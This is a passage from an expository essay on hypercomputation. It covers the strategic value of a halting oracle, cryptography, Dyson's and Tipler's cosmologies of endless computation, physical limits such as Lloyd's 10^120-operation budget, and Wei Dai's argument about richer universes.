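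A civilization with an oracle would still have to build the weapons it designs. The oracle doesn't supply ore, energy or factories, and the weapons can't travel faster than light or release more energy than their fuel contains. The oracle also can't replace missing measurements, so its forecasts of the rival's harvests or morale would remain uncertain. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* summarises similar criticisms of the idea that AI could win a war by itself. A new weapon may need slow experiments, may be hard to fit into existing forces, and may not work the first time. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects more generally that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power.

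People disagree about what the historical precedents show. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading group discussion led by Katja Grace (2014), one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few more cities would not have been decisive. The first participant also cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men defeated empires. Others pointed out that the conquerors had many local allies and their diseases killed their opponents.

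A rival's nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage harder to get. The oracle's owner would have to stop the rival's leaders from ordering retaliation, destroy every weapon that could carry it out, or survive the damage. An oracle might help disrupt the rival's command by forging orders, and help find the weapons by decrypting old messages that give their locations. It would do little against a submarine that has moved since its last report and accepts only orders authenticated with a shared secret.

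In the same discussion, AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that war requires large investments in people and equipment, and that only a rapid and unexpected jump in ability is likely to give a small group a decisive lead. An oracle would be such a jump. Its owner's most likely path to a decisive advantage therefore seems to be a surprise attack using forged signatures, before the rival notices. If the rival's weapons were isolated from networks and used one-time pads, the owner would probably have a large economic lead instead, which would grow over years and give the rival time to copy designs, steal the device or build its own.

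### When both sides have oracles

If both sides have oracles, computation no longer gives either an advantage. Each can read the other's old traffic, and both will use one-time pads for new messages. Neither can rely on predicting any single move by the other, for the same reasons that apply to any equally powerful agents.

A convoy can take a northern or a southern route, and a raider can wait on only one. If they meet in the north, the convoy loses 60 ships. If they meet in the south, it loses 30. If they don't meet, it loses none. The convoy's best plan is to go north with probability 1/3. The raider then expects to sink 20 ships wherever it waits, since 60 × 1/3 and 30 × 2/3 are both 20. If the raider also chooses the north with probability 1/3, the expected loss is 20 whichever route the convoy takes.

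A halting oracle could find the best plans for contests far too large for ordinary computers. But two owners would find the same plans, and neither could use an oracle to predict how a physical coin will land. The outcome would then depend on luck and on each side's starting position, including how many ships it had and how well it could watch the sea. This suggests that if both sides had oracles, the balance of power would again depend on resources, geography and measurement. That balance might still be unstable, because the best designs might favour attack.

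One-time pads would also protect a civilization with a halting oracle against one with a second-level oracle, because Shannon's proof that they are secure doesn't depend on what the attacker can compute. The weaker side's programs would have no such protection if the stronger side learned their code and starting state.

### Hiding, sharing or racing

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities, which still work when others know about them, from covert ones, which others would neutralise if they knew. An oracle gives its owner both. Better designs remain useful once known, but the owner can read and forge a rival's messages only until the rival changes its methods. The owner would have a strong reason to hide the device and to avoid acting on decrypted messages in ways that reveal their source. Britain had the same problem with the German messages it decrypted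 in the Second World War, and kept its success secret for almost thirty years afterwards.

Participants in *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, a discussion of fast solvers for NP-complete problems, disagreed about secrecy. One thought that anybody who discovered such a method should keep it very quiet. Another preferred to release it, because others would probably find it too and it would do a lot of everyday good. Breaking codes causes less harm when everyone knows it is possible. As a compromise, the first proposed demonstrating the method anonymously and publishing it a year or two later, to give banks and others time to change their systems. The warning would protect future messages, but those already recorded would still become readable.

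An oracle's owner could also share answers without sharing the device, although customers' questions would show the owner what they were working on.

Rivals who knew that an oracle was possible might race to build one. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to neglect safety to finish first. More teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger. The model applies only partly to oracles, because a device that answers yes or no has no aims of its own. The closest equivalent would be a race to use the oracle, for instance by building an agent like AIXI before anyone knew how to give it acceptable goals.

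Fear of losing the race could also lead a rival to sabotage or attack the project, as some strategists expect with advanced AI. The risk would depend on how easily rivals could detect the project. If an oracle had to be built near a black hole, other civilizations might see the work and have years to respond. If it fitted in a laboratory, nobody could be sure that a rival didn't already have one. A cautious civilization would then use one-time pads for any secret that had to last, even if it thought an oracle unlikely, because it couldn't take back what it had already transmitted.

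## Endless computation in Dyson's and Tipler's cosmologies

A civilization without an oracle might still compute forever, and would then settle on the right answer to every limit-computable question. Whether this is possible depends on physics, because stars burn out and the energy within reach is limited. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a limited supply of energy could sustain an unlimited amount of thought.

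### Thinking slowly to save energy

Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material, so it could move to hardware that works at any temperature. He also assumed that a colder copy of a mind has the same experiences at a speed proportional to its temperature. A mind at 150 K (kelvin, degrees above absolute zero) would think half as fast as one at 300 K.

1. The speed of thought is proportional to T. The total amount of thinking, which Dyson calls subjective time, is therefore proportional to the integral of T over time.

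2. Each moment of thought produces a fixed amount of entropy, about 10^23 bits for a human. The energy needed to get rid of it as heat is proportional to T. Since the number of thoughts per second is also proportional to T, the power needed is proportional to T². At half the temperature, a joule buys twice as many thoughts.

3. The heat has to escape into space. Dyson showed that a radiator with a fixed number of electrons can emit at most a power proportional to T³, which falls faster than T². Below some temperature, a mind that is always awake makes heat faster than it can shed it. For a society as complex as humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere, this happens at about 10^(−21) K. A society stuck at a fixed temperature uses energy at a fixed rate and eventually runs out.

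4. The society can hibernate, switching its minds off while the radiator keeps working. If it is awake for a fraction g of the time, and g falls in proportion to T, its average heat output falls as T³, in step with the radiator.

Now let T fall with time t as t^(−α). The two totals, from today onwards, are

subjective time ∝ ∫ g·T dt ∝ ∫ t^(−2α) dt

energy used ∝ ∫ g·T² dt ∝ ∫ t^(−3α) dt

Such an integral is finite if the exponent of t is below −1 and infinite if it is above −1. So for any α between 1/3 and 1/2, subjective time is infinite and the energy used is finite.

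Dyson's example has α = 3/8. When the universe is 256 times its present age, a society that started at 300 K will be at 37.5 K and awake one-eighth of the time. It will think at 1/64 of its original average speed, use 1/512 of its original power, and have used half of all the energy it will ever need. The next quarter of the total supports four times as much thinking as the first half did, the next eighth supports four times as much again, and so on forever. In all, a society as complex as ours needs about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

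Memory must also grow, because a civilization with a fixed number of memory states must eventually repeat itself. Dyson thought immortality hardly worthwhile for people who had to erase the memory of their origins to make room for new memories. Since a fixed number of atoms can hold only a limited number of digital bits, he proposed storing information in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, people could measure the angle to more and more digits, and the number of digits would grow as the logarithm of time.

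Even memory growth this slow is enough for endless computation. The civilization can restart its unfinished programs whenever its memory has grown. Each attempt gets more memory and time than the last, so any program that halts will eventually have enough of both to finish.

### Krauss and Starkman's objections

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued that no civilization can last forever in any expanding universe. Several of their objections concern hibernation. A sleeping civilization needs an alarm clock, which also uses energy and has a minimum working temperature. Every clock eventually breaks, and nobody can repair it if everybody is asleep.

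Whether breakdowns are fatal depends on how their likelihood changes from one sleep to the next. If each sleep carries a 1% risk, the chance of surviving a thousand of them is about 1 in 23,000. If the risk is 1% the first time and halves each time after that, the chance of surviving them all is about 98%. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, cite a result that backup copies can have a similar effect if their number keeps growing, even very slowly. But the copies need material, and Krauss and Starkman calculate that a civilization can only ever collect a finite amount of it.

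Their broadest objection comes from quantum mechanics. A finite system has a lowest-energy state, separated by a gap from the next one up. Once the temperature is far below that gap, the system can no longer absorb or emit energy, so it freezes. They also considered *reversible* computing, in which a computer never discards information and so need not, in principle, give off heat. But a civilization with limited memory must eventually erase something to record anything new. Without erasure it could only rearrange the same data, and they did not consider that life.

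Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted this argument for digital life but replied that it fails for something like the Black Cloud in Fred Hoyle's novel, an intelligent cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. Such a cloud would expand as it cooled, and the number of states open to each grain would grow without limit, so there would be no fixed gap. This answers the freezing objection but not the problem of the broken clocks.

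Dyson supported his preference for analog life with a theorem by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards. They showed that a wave can start from values a program can compute and later have, at a certain point, a strength that no program can compute. He wrote that a simple analog device could measure that strength. If so, analog life might be a hypercomputer as well as immortal. But a real instrument gives only finitely many digits, and the wave must start out as specified down to arbitrarily fine detail. Siegelmann's networks have the same problem because they need infinitely precise connections. Dyson said that the theorem doesn't prove that analog life would survive better.

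### A floor under the temperature

The accelerating expansion of the universe, which astronomers discovered in 1998, is a more serious problem for both kinds of life. If a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never thins out, drives the acceleration, every observer has a horizon beyond which no signal can reach them. The horizon gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature of about 2.7 × 10^(−30) K. A civilization can't cool itself below this temperature without using more energy than it saves. Each thought then requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only finitely many thoughts. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson's later work for the conclusion that his scenario fails if the acceleration continues.

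The *aestivation hypothesis* of Sandberg and colleagues rests on the same temperature floor. (To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season.) Erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K and will reach the floor in about 1.4 trillion years, when a joule will be enough for roughly 10^30 times as many erasures as it is today. On these figures, converting the Earth's mass to energy then would power more computing than converting the mass of the whole observable universe would now. Advanced aliens may therefore have gathered their resources and gone to sleep, which would explain why we don't see them.

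Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that erasing a bit requires somewhere to put the entropy, not energy as such. Today's universe is full of hot and cold objects side by side, and a civilization can move one bit of entropy into them for each bit it erases, whatever the temperature of the sky. It can do this now without reducing how much it can compute later.

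Waiting helps only after a civilization has evened out every such difference in all the matter it can reach. In their model, a store of heat at 300 K would allow about a thousand times as many erasures under a 0.003 K sky as under a 3 K sky. Even then, the civilization could start earlier by walling off some of the background radiation and using it as a cold store.

The critics seem to be right about the thermodynamics, and their argument gives aliens a reason to take control of matter early, which would make them easier to see. Neither side shows that computation could be endless. Sandberg and colleagues accept that a constant floor allows only finitely many irreversible steps, and they expect that even a civilization using reversible computation would have to erase bits to correct errors.

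### Tipler's Omega Point

Dyson had also considered a universe that stops expanding and collapses. If τ is the time left before the end, the background temperature rises as τ^(−2/3). A civilization whose temperature rose with the background would have a finite subjective time, because the integral of τ^(−2/3) down to zero is finite. It would also need infinite energy, because the integral of τ^(−4/3) diverges. He concluded that life in such a universe was doomed.

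The physicist Frank Tipler proposed instead that a civilization could think infinitely many thoughts in a finite time by speeding up enough, for example by doing each billion steps in half the time that remains. This requires unlimited energy, which Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, argues the collapse of a closed universe would provide. In such a universe, the positive energy of matter and radiation and the negative energy of gravity add up to zero. As the universe shrinks, the gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, so the positive energy can grow without limit.

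Tipler's scheme requires a universe that is finite in size, collapses, and has no horizons, so that every part stays in contact with every other until the end. All paths then end at a single point, which he calls the Omega Point.

Tipler, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography*, claims that known physics requires all this:

1. In a universe that lasted forever, black holes would evaporate completely and destroy the information inside them. Quantum mechanics forbids this, so the universe must end first.

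2. There is a limit to how much entropy a region can hold. If horizons existed near the end, the limit would shrink towards zero with the universe. But entropy can't decrease, so there are no horizons.

3. The collapse is chaotic and would almost certainly produce horizons by itself. Intelligent life must therefore be present to steer it, with infinitely many adjustments.

Many physicists who study black holes now think that the information escapes with the radiation. If they are right, the first step fails. The third step is weak because when premises lead to a state of the universe that is infinitely unlikely unless somebody arranges it, the natural response is to doubt a premise.

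Critics have also disputed the claim that memory could grow without limit. The cosmologists George Ellis and David Coule objected that the limit on information near the end should fall to zero as the universe shrinks. Tipler replied in *Genesis* that this form of the limit would violate the second law of thermodynamics at energies far below those where known physics is expected to fail. Even if his reply rules out this form of the limit, it doesn't show that information can grow forever.

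The scenario also relies on physics that nobody has tested. Tipler told John Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that almost all the computation would happen when the universe was smaller than the Planck length. He admitted that he had predicted the acceleration for the contracting phase instead of the expanding one, and called this "the worst mistake of my life". He now holds that future life will control the acceleration. Nothing observed suggests that the universe will collapse.

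### Is dark energy changing?

*Dark energy* is whatever drives the acceleration, and a cosmological constant is only the simplest candidate. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument team, which maps galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has weakened over the past few billion years. Combined with other data, the team's measurements favoured a changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of supernovae the analysis included. Physicists usually require five to claim a discovery. Later that year, researchers recalibrated the supernova set behind the highest figure, which lowered that figure to 3.2.

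In November 2025 a group at Yonsei University in South Korea claimed that the universe's expansion has already begun to slow, after correcting the brightness of exploding stars for the age of the stars they came from. Other astronomers had disputed an earlier version of this correction in 2020.

All these measurements concern the past, but endless computation depends on the whole future.

| What dark energy does | Lowest temperature | Prospects for endless computation |
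|---|---|---|
| Stays constant, or levels off above zero | Fixed, though it may be lower than 2.7 × 10^(−30) K | None on a finite supply of energy |
| Thins out towards zero | Falls towards zero | Dyson's integrals work again, but the broken clocks remain |
| Becomes negative | Rises in the end, as the universe collapses | Only if life can prevent horizons |

The second case might even remove the limit on energy. Krauss and Starkman assumed that the universe expands equally in all directions, but *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* shows that in an infinite space without a positive cosmological constant or anything similar, a civilization could draw energy forever from small differences in the expansion between directions. The third case helps Tipler less than it seems to, because he rules out collapse caused by a negative cosmological constant.

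If the 2025 results hold up, they would remove the strongest reason to think endless computation is impossible, but they wouldn't show that it is possible.

### Why endless steps are not an oracle

Even if Dyson or Tipler is right and a civilization completes infinitely many steps, it has no halting oracle, because at every moment of its history it has completed only finitely many.

In Tipler's universe, infinitely many steps fit into a finite time, as they do in the accelerating computer that finishes after one minute. The accelerating computer is useful because somebody can read the result once the minute is over. But in Tipler's universe everybody's history ends at the Omega Point, so there is no later time at which anyone could read a result. Tipler himself compares the final intelligence to a universal Turing machine.

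The civilization would still eventually confirm every true Σ1 statement, which no finite civilization could do. It would therefore find any counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, however large.

A civilization that could compute forever would also eventually reach the right answers to limit-computable questions, though without knowing when it had. For example, it could run all the six-state Turing machines side by side and keep a record of which halted machine ran longest. The record would eventually be correct and never need to change again, but nobody could tell that this had happened without a proof that all the machines still running will never halt. Somebody may find such a proof for six states, but the standard axioms of mathematics, if they are consistent, can't supply one for 215 states.

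The civilization also could not calculate how long to run each program before concluding that it will never halt, because that would require a computable upper bound on the Busy Beaver numbers, and none exists.

By contrast, a civilization with a halting oracle and a finite lifetime could ask only finitely many questions, but it would have each answer in time to use it.

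## If hypercomputation is impossible: the ceiling on what any civilization can do

No civilization will ever have an oracle if the physical Church-Turing thesis is true. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (Ord, 2024) calls the thesis the default, though unproven, hypothesis in computer science and physics. Whether it holds depends on the laws of nature, so the impossibility of hypercomputation would be a law of physics, like the rule that no signal travels faster than light. Such a law would rest on evidence and could turn out to be wrong.

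### What would count for or against a "no"

The best evidence that hypercomputation is impossible would be a theorem in a well-supported theory of physics. The failure of a particular design is weaker evidence because, as *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* warns, somebody may think of a more ingenious one. Wüthrich (2014), in *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer*, suggested that quantum theory and eventually quantum gravity might decide the matter. Borsten and Kim's calculation, which counts against relativistic hypercomputers, is a step in that direction.

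In one of their cases, a traveller accelerates away from a computer and later meets it again, having aged less than the computer, which has had extra time to work. But quantum theory implies that an accelerating observer detects a temperature proportional to her acceleration, so the highest temperature she can survive limits the gain. By their formula, a traveller who can stand room temperature could gain a factor of at most about e^(10^14) for each second she lives through. The gain therefore can't be infinite, but it can still be enormous. Their argument also assumes that the observer has a body. They set aside the case of a mind that could travel as a light signal, which would experience no time on the journey.

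A physical system can be easy to simulate even when some questions about it are unanswerable, so such questions are not evidence that hypercomputation is possible. For example, a computer can easily run each step of the six-state Turing machine Antihydra, although nobody knows whether it ever halts. According to *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), evidence for hypercomputation would have to be a process that needs the answer to an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next.

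Ord gives a hypothetical example of such a process, a lamp that switches on and off at ever longer intervals, with the nth interval lasting at least BB(n) seconds. Anyone who timed the nth interval would have an upper bound on BB(n) and could use it to settle whether any n-state machine halts. The lamp doesn't need unlimited speed, mass or energy, and it can be unreliable. If it misses a switch, two intervals merge and every later one moves up one place in the count, so the intervals grow even faster. If hypercomputation is impossible, no such lamp can exist, and neither can any other measurable quantity that grows at least as fast as the Busy Beaver numbers.

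Watching the lamp could never prove what it was, just as watching a claimed oracle could not. The lamp's first five intervals might last 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 seconds, the last about a year and a half, but a timer that stored those five numbers would produce the same intervals.

Nature might also contain hypercomputation that nobody can harness, a possibility Ord (2002) distinguishes from nature containing none. Either case would limit a civilization's powers in the same way.

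### What would stay out of reach

Suppose a civilization lists the programs it has shown never halt, and it never makes a mistake. If the physical thesis is true, a Turing machine could simulate the civilization and print the same list. No Turing machine can print a list of exactly the programs that never halt, so the civilization's list must leave some out, even if the civilization lasts forever. Physical randomness doesn't help, because a machine with a source of random bits has zero chance of printing exactly the complete list.

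The civilization could still get a single question right by luck, for example by adopting the axiom that a certain program never halts. Running the program long enough would refute the axiom if it were false, but the civilization may never be able to confirm it if it is true. Mathematicians may also find good reasons for new axioms, but a simulation of the civilization would include that work, so the limit still applies. The same is true of insight, provided that brains obey the same physics.

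AIXI would remain an ideal, since it needs an oracle, and builders would have to settle for agents that consider fewer hypotheses.

The impossibility of hypercomputation would also be reassuring, because the limit would apply equally to rivals, aliens and machines of any intelligence. An opponent could have a larger computer, better data or a faster method, but it could not answer questions that no Turing machine can answer.

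### Speed, memory and heat

Physical limits on computation are much tighter than Turing's, because a Turing machine has unlimited time and tape, while a real computer has limited energy, space and cooling.

A computer's energy limits its speed. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least h/4E to change into a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. Over a long series of such states, the limit is 2E/h changes per second. One joule therefore allows about 3 × 10^33 operations per second, and the entire mass-energy of a kilogram of matter allows about 3 × 10^50.

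This limit isn't quite as firm as it looks. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes quantum systems that carry out any number of steps while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. Each system is spread across many steps at once, so each state overlaps heavily with the next. Jordan concludes that energy limits computing speed only in combination with limits on how densely a computer can store information and how fast signals travel. In his basic design, the clock uses one quantum bit per step, so a limit on memory would also limit the number of steps.

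Energy and size together limit memory. The Bekenstein bound says that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, works this out as 44 bits for a proton and about 4 million for a hydrogen atom. A one-kilogram computer with a radius of one metre could hold at most 2.6 × 10^43 bits. Usable memory would be far smaller, and packing in more matter eventually turns the computer into a black hole.

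Heat is the third limit, because erasing a bit takes at least the minimum energy given earlier, a rule known as Landauer's principle. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) puts a modern transistor's energy use at about 10^(−16) joules per operation, which is tens of thousands of times this minimum at room temperature. Reversible computers can avoid erasing data but still have to correct errors, and each correction moves some disorder into the surroundings. If one operation in 10^15 goes wrong, the computer must erase at least about one bit for every 2 × 10^13 operations. That would produce far less heat than today's transistors do, but the total would still grow in proportion to the length of the calculation.

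### A budget for the universe

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, combined these limits to estimate how much computing all the matter within our horizon could have done since the Big Bang. Leaving out small numerical factors, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Light has had time to cross a region with a volume of about (ct)³, where t is the age of the universe. The universe is close to the density at which its expansion and its gravity balance, which is about 1/(Gt²), where G is the gravitational constant. The energy in the region is therefore about c⁵t/G.

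2. Dividing this energy by ħ gives the number of operations per second, c⁵t/(Għ).

3. Over a time t, this adds up to c⁵t²/(Għ), which equals (t/t_P)². Here t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^(−44) seconds.

Lloyd rounds the answer to 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits, or on 10^120 bits if gravity can also store information. With the current figure of 13.8 billion years for the age of the universe, the formula gives 6.5 × 10^121 operations. *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound for Complexity* gives a similar limit of 10^122 bits on what our region of the universe can hold.

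Future computation appears no less limited. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman assumed that a cosmological constant will keep accelerating the universe's expansion. A civilization could then collect energy only from within half the distance to its horizon, an eighth of the volume, and expansion would reduce the returning radiation to an eighth of its energy on average. That leaves 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, which is enough to process 1.35 × 10^120 bits at the lowest temperature the universe will ever reach. Leaving computers where the matter is and sending back only their results would allow about a sixth as much computation, because each computer eventually loses contact.

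This is about 400 doublings, so Krauss and Starkman calculated that computing power can double every 18 months for at most 600 years. Their limit no longer holds if dark energy fades away.

### Why a finite region is weaker than a Turing machine

Extra time can't make up for finite memory. Suppose a device reads a row of opening brackets followed by a row of closing ones, and has to report whether the numbers match. If it has only 1,000 possible states, two different numbers of opening brackets between 0 and 1,000 must leave it in the same state. If each is then followed by a closing row that matches only the first, the device will give the same answer both times, and one answer will be wrong. A Turing machine avoids this by writing the count on its unlimited tape.

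A region that holds 10^122 bits has 2^(10^122) possible states, so it would fail this way only on rows of brackets too long for anyone to write. The limit on operations matters far sooner, because 10^122 operations can reach only a tiny fraction of those states.

A finite universe would not by itself settle whether hypercomputation is possible. Kieu (2018), in *Finiteness of the universe and computation beyond Turing computability*, calls it a misconception that finiteness would rule out hypercomputation and leave Turing's model intact. A finite universe has no room for the endless tape that Turing's model requires. It could still contain a device that correctly answers every halting question up to 1,000 bits long. Some Turing machine has those answers in a table, but a civilization without the device would have no way of finding out which one.

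In practice, a large enough finite calculation is as unreachable as an uncomputable one. Yudkowsky, in *Unphysically large finite computer*, guesses that a clever civilization might get 10^100 operations out of our universe, and says that 10^(10^100) would require outlasting proton decay. BB(6) is finite, but nobody will ever run a machine for that many steps.

### A search of 405 bits

Suppose a civilization has a budget of 10^122 operations and looks for a secret string of bits by trying every possibility, at one operation per try. It can search every string of 405 bits, since 2^405 is about 8 × 10^121, but not every string of 406 bits, since 2^406 is about 1.7 × 10^122. A budget a million times larger would raise this limit by only 20 bits, and if each try took a million operations, the limit would fall by 20 bits.

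A string of 405 bits is about 50 characters of computer text. Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so the same budget could list every possible protein 93 amino acids long, but not every one 94 long. The two kinds of chain in human haemoglobin are 141 and 146 amino acids long.

Quantum computers can search more possibilities in the same number of steps. Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, finds one marked item among N in roughly √N steps, and other researchers had already proved that no quantum algorithm that only tests candidates can do fundamentally better. With 10^122 steps, Grover's algorithm could search all keys of about 810 bits. It would find a random 1,000-bit key in that many steps with a probability below 10^(−56). Such a key is safe from any brute-force search, although a weakness in the cipher could make the search unnecessary.

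The same arithmetic applies to cut-down versions of AIXI. Hutter's AIXI-tl considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for t steps, so it needs about t × 2^l steps for each decision. If t is a billion, the whole budget would be used up by one decision with l at about 375.

### What cleverness can still do

These limits apply to trying every possibility, which is rarely necessary. Evolution found haemoglobin without listing all the alternatives. How much clever methods can help in general depends on whether P equals NP, that is, whether a fast method exists for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The table compares the steps needed to find a design of n bits by brute force, by Grover's algorithm, and by a method that takes n³ steps.

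| Length of the design | Trying everything | Grover's algorithm | A method taking n³ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 10^30 | 10^15 | 10^6 |
| 405 bits | 8 × 10^121 | 9 × 10^60 | 7 × 10^7 |
| 1,000 bits | 10^301 | 3 × 10^150 | 10^9 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 10^301,030 | 10^150,515 | 10^18 |

A method like the one in the last column would do most of what a halting oracle could do for design and code-breaking, so its owner would lose little by not having a hypercomputer. Even if hypercomputation were firmly ruled out, a rival might still surprise others with such a method. But P = NP would not guarantee one, because a method that takes n^100 steps counts as fast in theory yet needs 10^300 steps for a 1,000-bit input.

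Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, in which case no fast method works for every such problem. Better algorithms would still allow larger problems to be solved in the same number of steps. The fastest 3-SAT algorithms with proven bounds take about 1.31^n steps for n variables in the worst case, so 10^122 steps would cover roughly 1,000 variables, compared with 405 for trying every combination. Typical cases are often much easier, and approximate answers are often good enough. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, even if P equals NP.

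### Universes with more computation

Some people, such as *total utilitarians*, would find a budget of 10^122 operations disappointing. Total utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being, so a universe that can support more lives matters more to them. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) that they should care about universes much richer in computation than ours.

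Dai had earlier suggested a reason to care less about a small universe. Suppose a utilitarian and a selfish person made a deal before anyone knew how much computation our universe allows. The utilitarian would pay $1 million if the universe turned out to be small, and the selfish person would pay $100,000 if it turned out to be vast. Both would have gladly agreed, because the utilitarian values extra money far more in a vast universe. Since our universe appears to be small, perhaps the utilitarian should now act as if they had made the deal and give up some influence here.

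For those who reject that argument, Dai offers another:

1. According to the physicist Max Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, every mathematical structure exists as a physical universe. Some of these universes have far more computing power than ours, and some have halting oracles.

2. Some of the richer universes probably run simulations of ours.

3. Our descendants might get out of such a simulation by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of its owners. The owners might also let them out, from kindness or because they wanted company.

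4. Our choices could matter even without a simulation. If somebody asks a halting oracle a question whose answer depends on what we decide, our decision affects what happens in that universe.

5. The value at stake could therefore dwarf everything that our own universe can support.

The last step depends on multiplying a small probability by a large value. Suppose a richer universe can perform 10^1000 operations, and the chance that our choices affect all of them is 10^(−100). The expected gain is then 10^900 operations, compared with 10^122 in our universe. Hypercomputation makes this more extreme, because a machine that completed infinitely many steps might support infinitely many lives. Even if we firmly conclude that such a machine is impossible, there is always some small chance that we are wrong, and any chance above zero multiplied by an infinite value is infinite. An oracle that only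 gives answers would add much less value on this view, because its owners would still have limited matter and energy to support lives.

This resembles a puzzle called *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands money, promising to use magical powers to help an unimaginable number of people. If the promised number is large enough, multiplying it by the probability that the stranger is telling the truth seems to favour paying, however implausible the stranger is. Dai isn't sure whether his argument is a case of this. He replies that he is only asking people to get into a position to work out the right answer, not to pay.

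There are several objections to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values. If value levels off, so that no outcome is worth more than, say, a million times our whole future, a one in 10^12 chance of even the best outcome adds almost nothing. And if every action has some chance of an infinitely valuable result, every action has the same infinite expected value, so the calculation can't favour one over another.

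The weakest point seems to be the link between our choices and the other universes. No known experiment could show that they exist, and nobody can tell whether a particular action would help or harm the people in them. If the two are equally likely, help and harm cancel out, however large the numbers. Dai accepts that mistakes are very easy to make here and that no evidence would correct them, so he doesn't recommend trying to influence other universes now. He wants humanity to become better at philosophy first, partly by building AI systems that can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of deferring to them. A later reviewer of the essay agreed that people with present-day brains should leave such attempts to far more capable successors.
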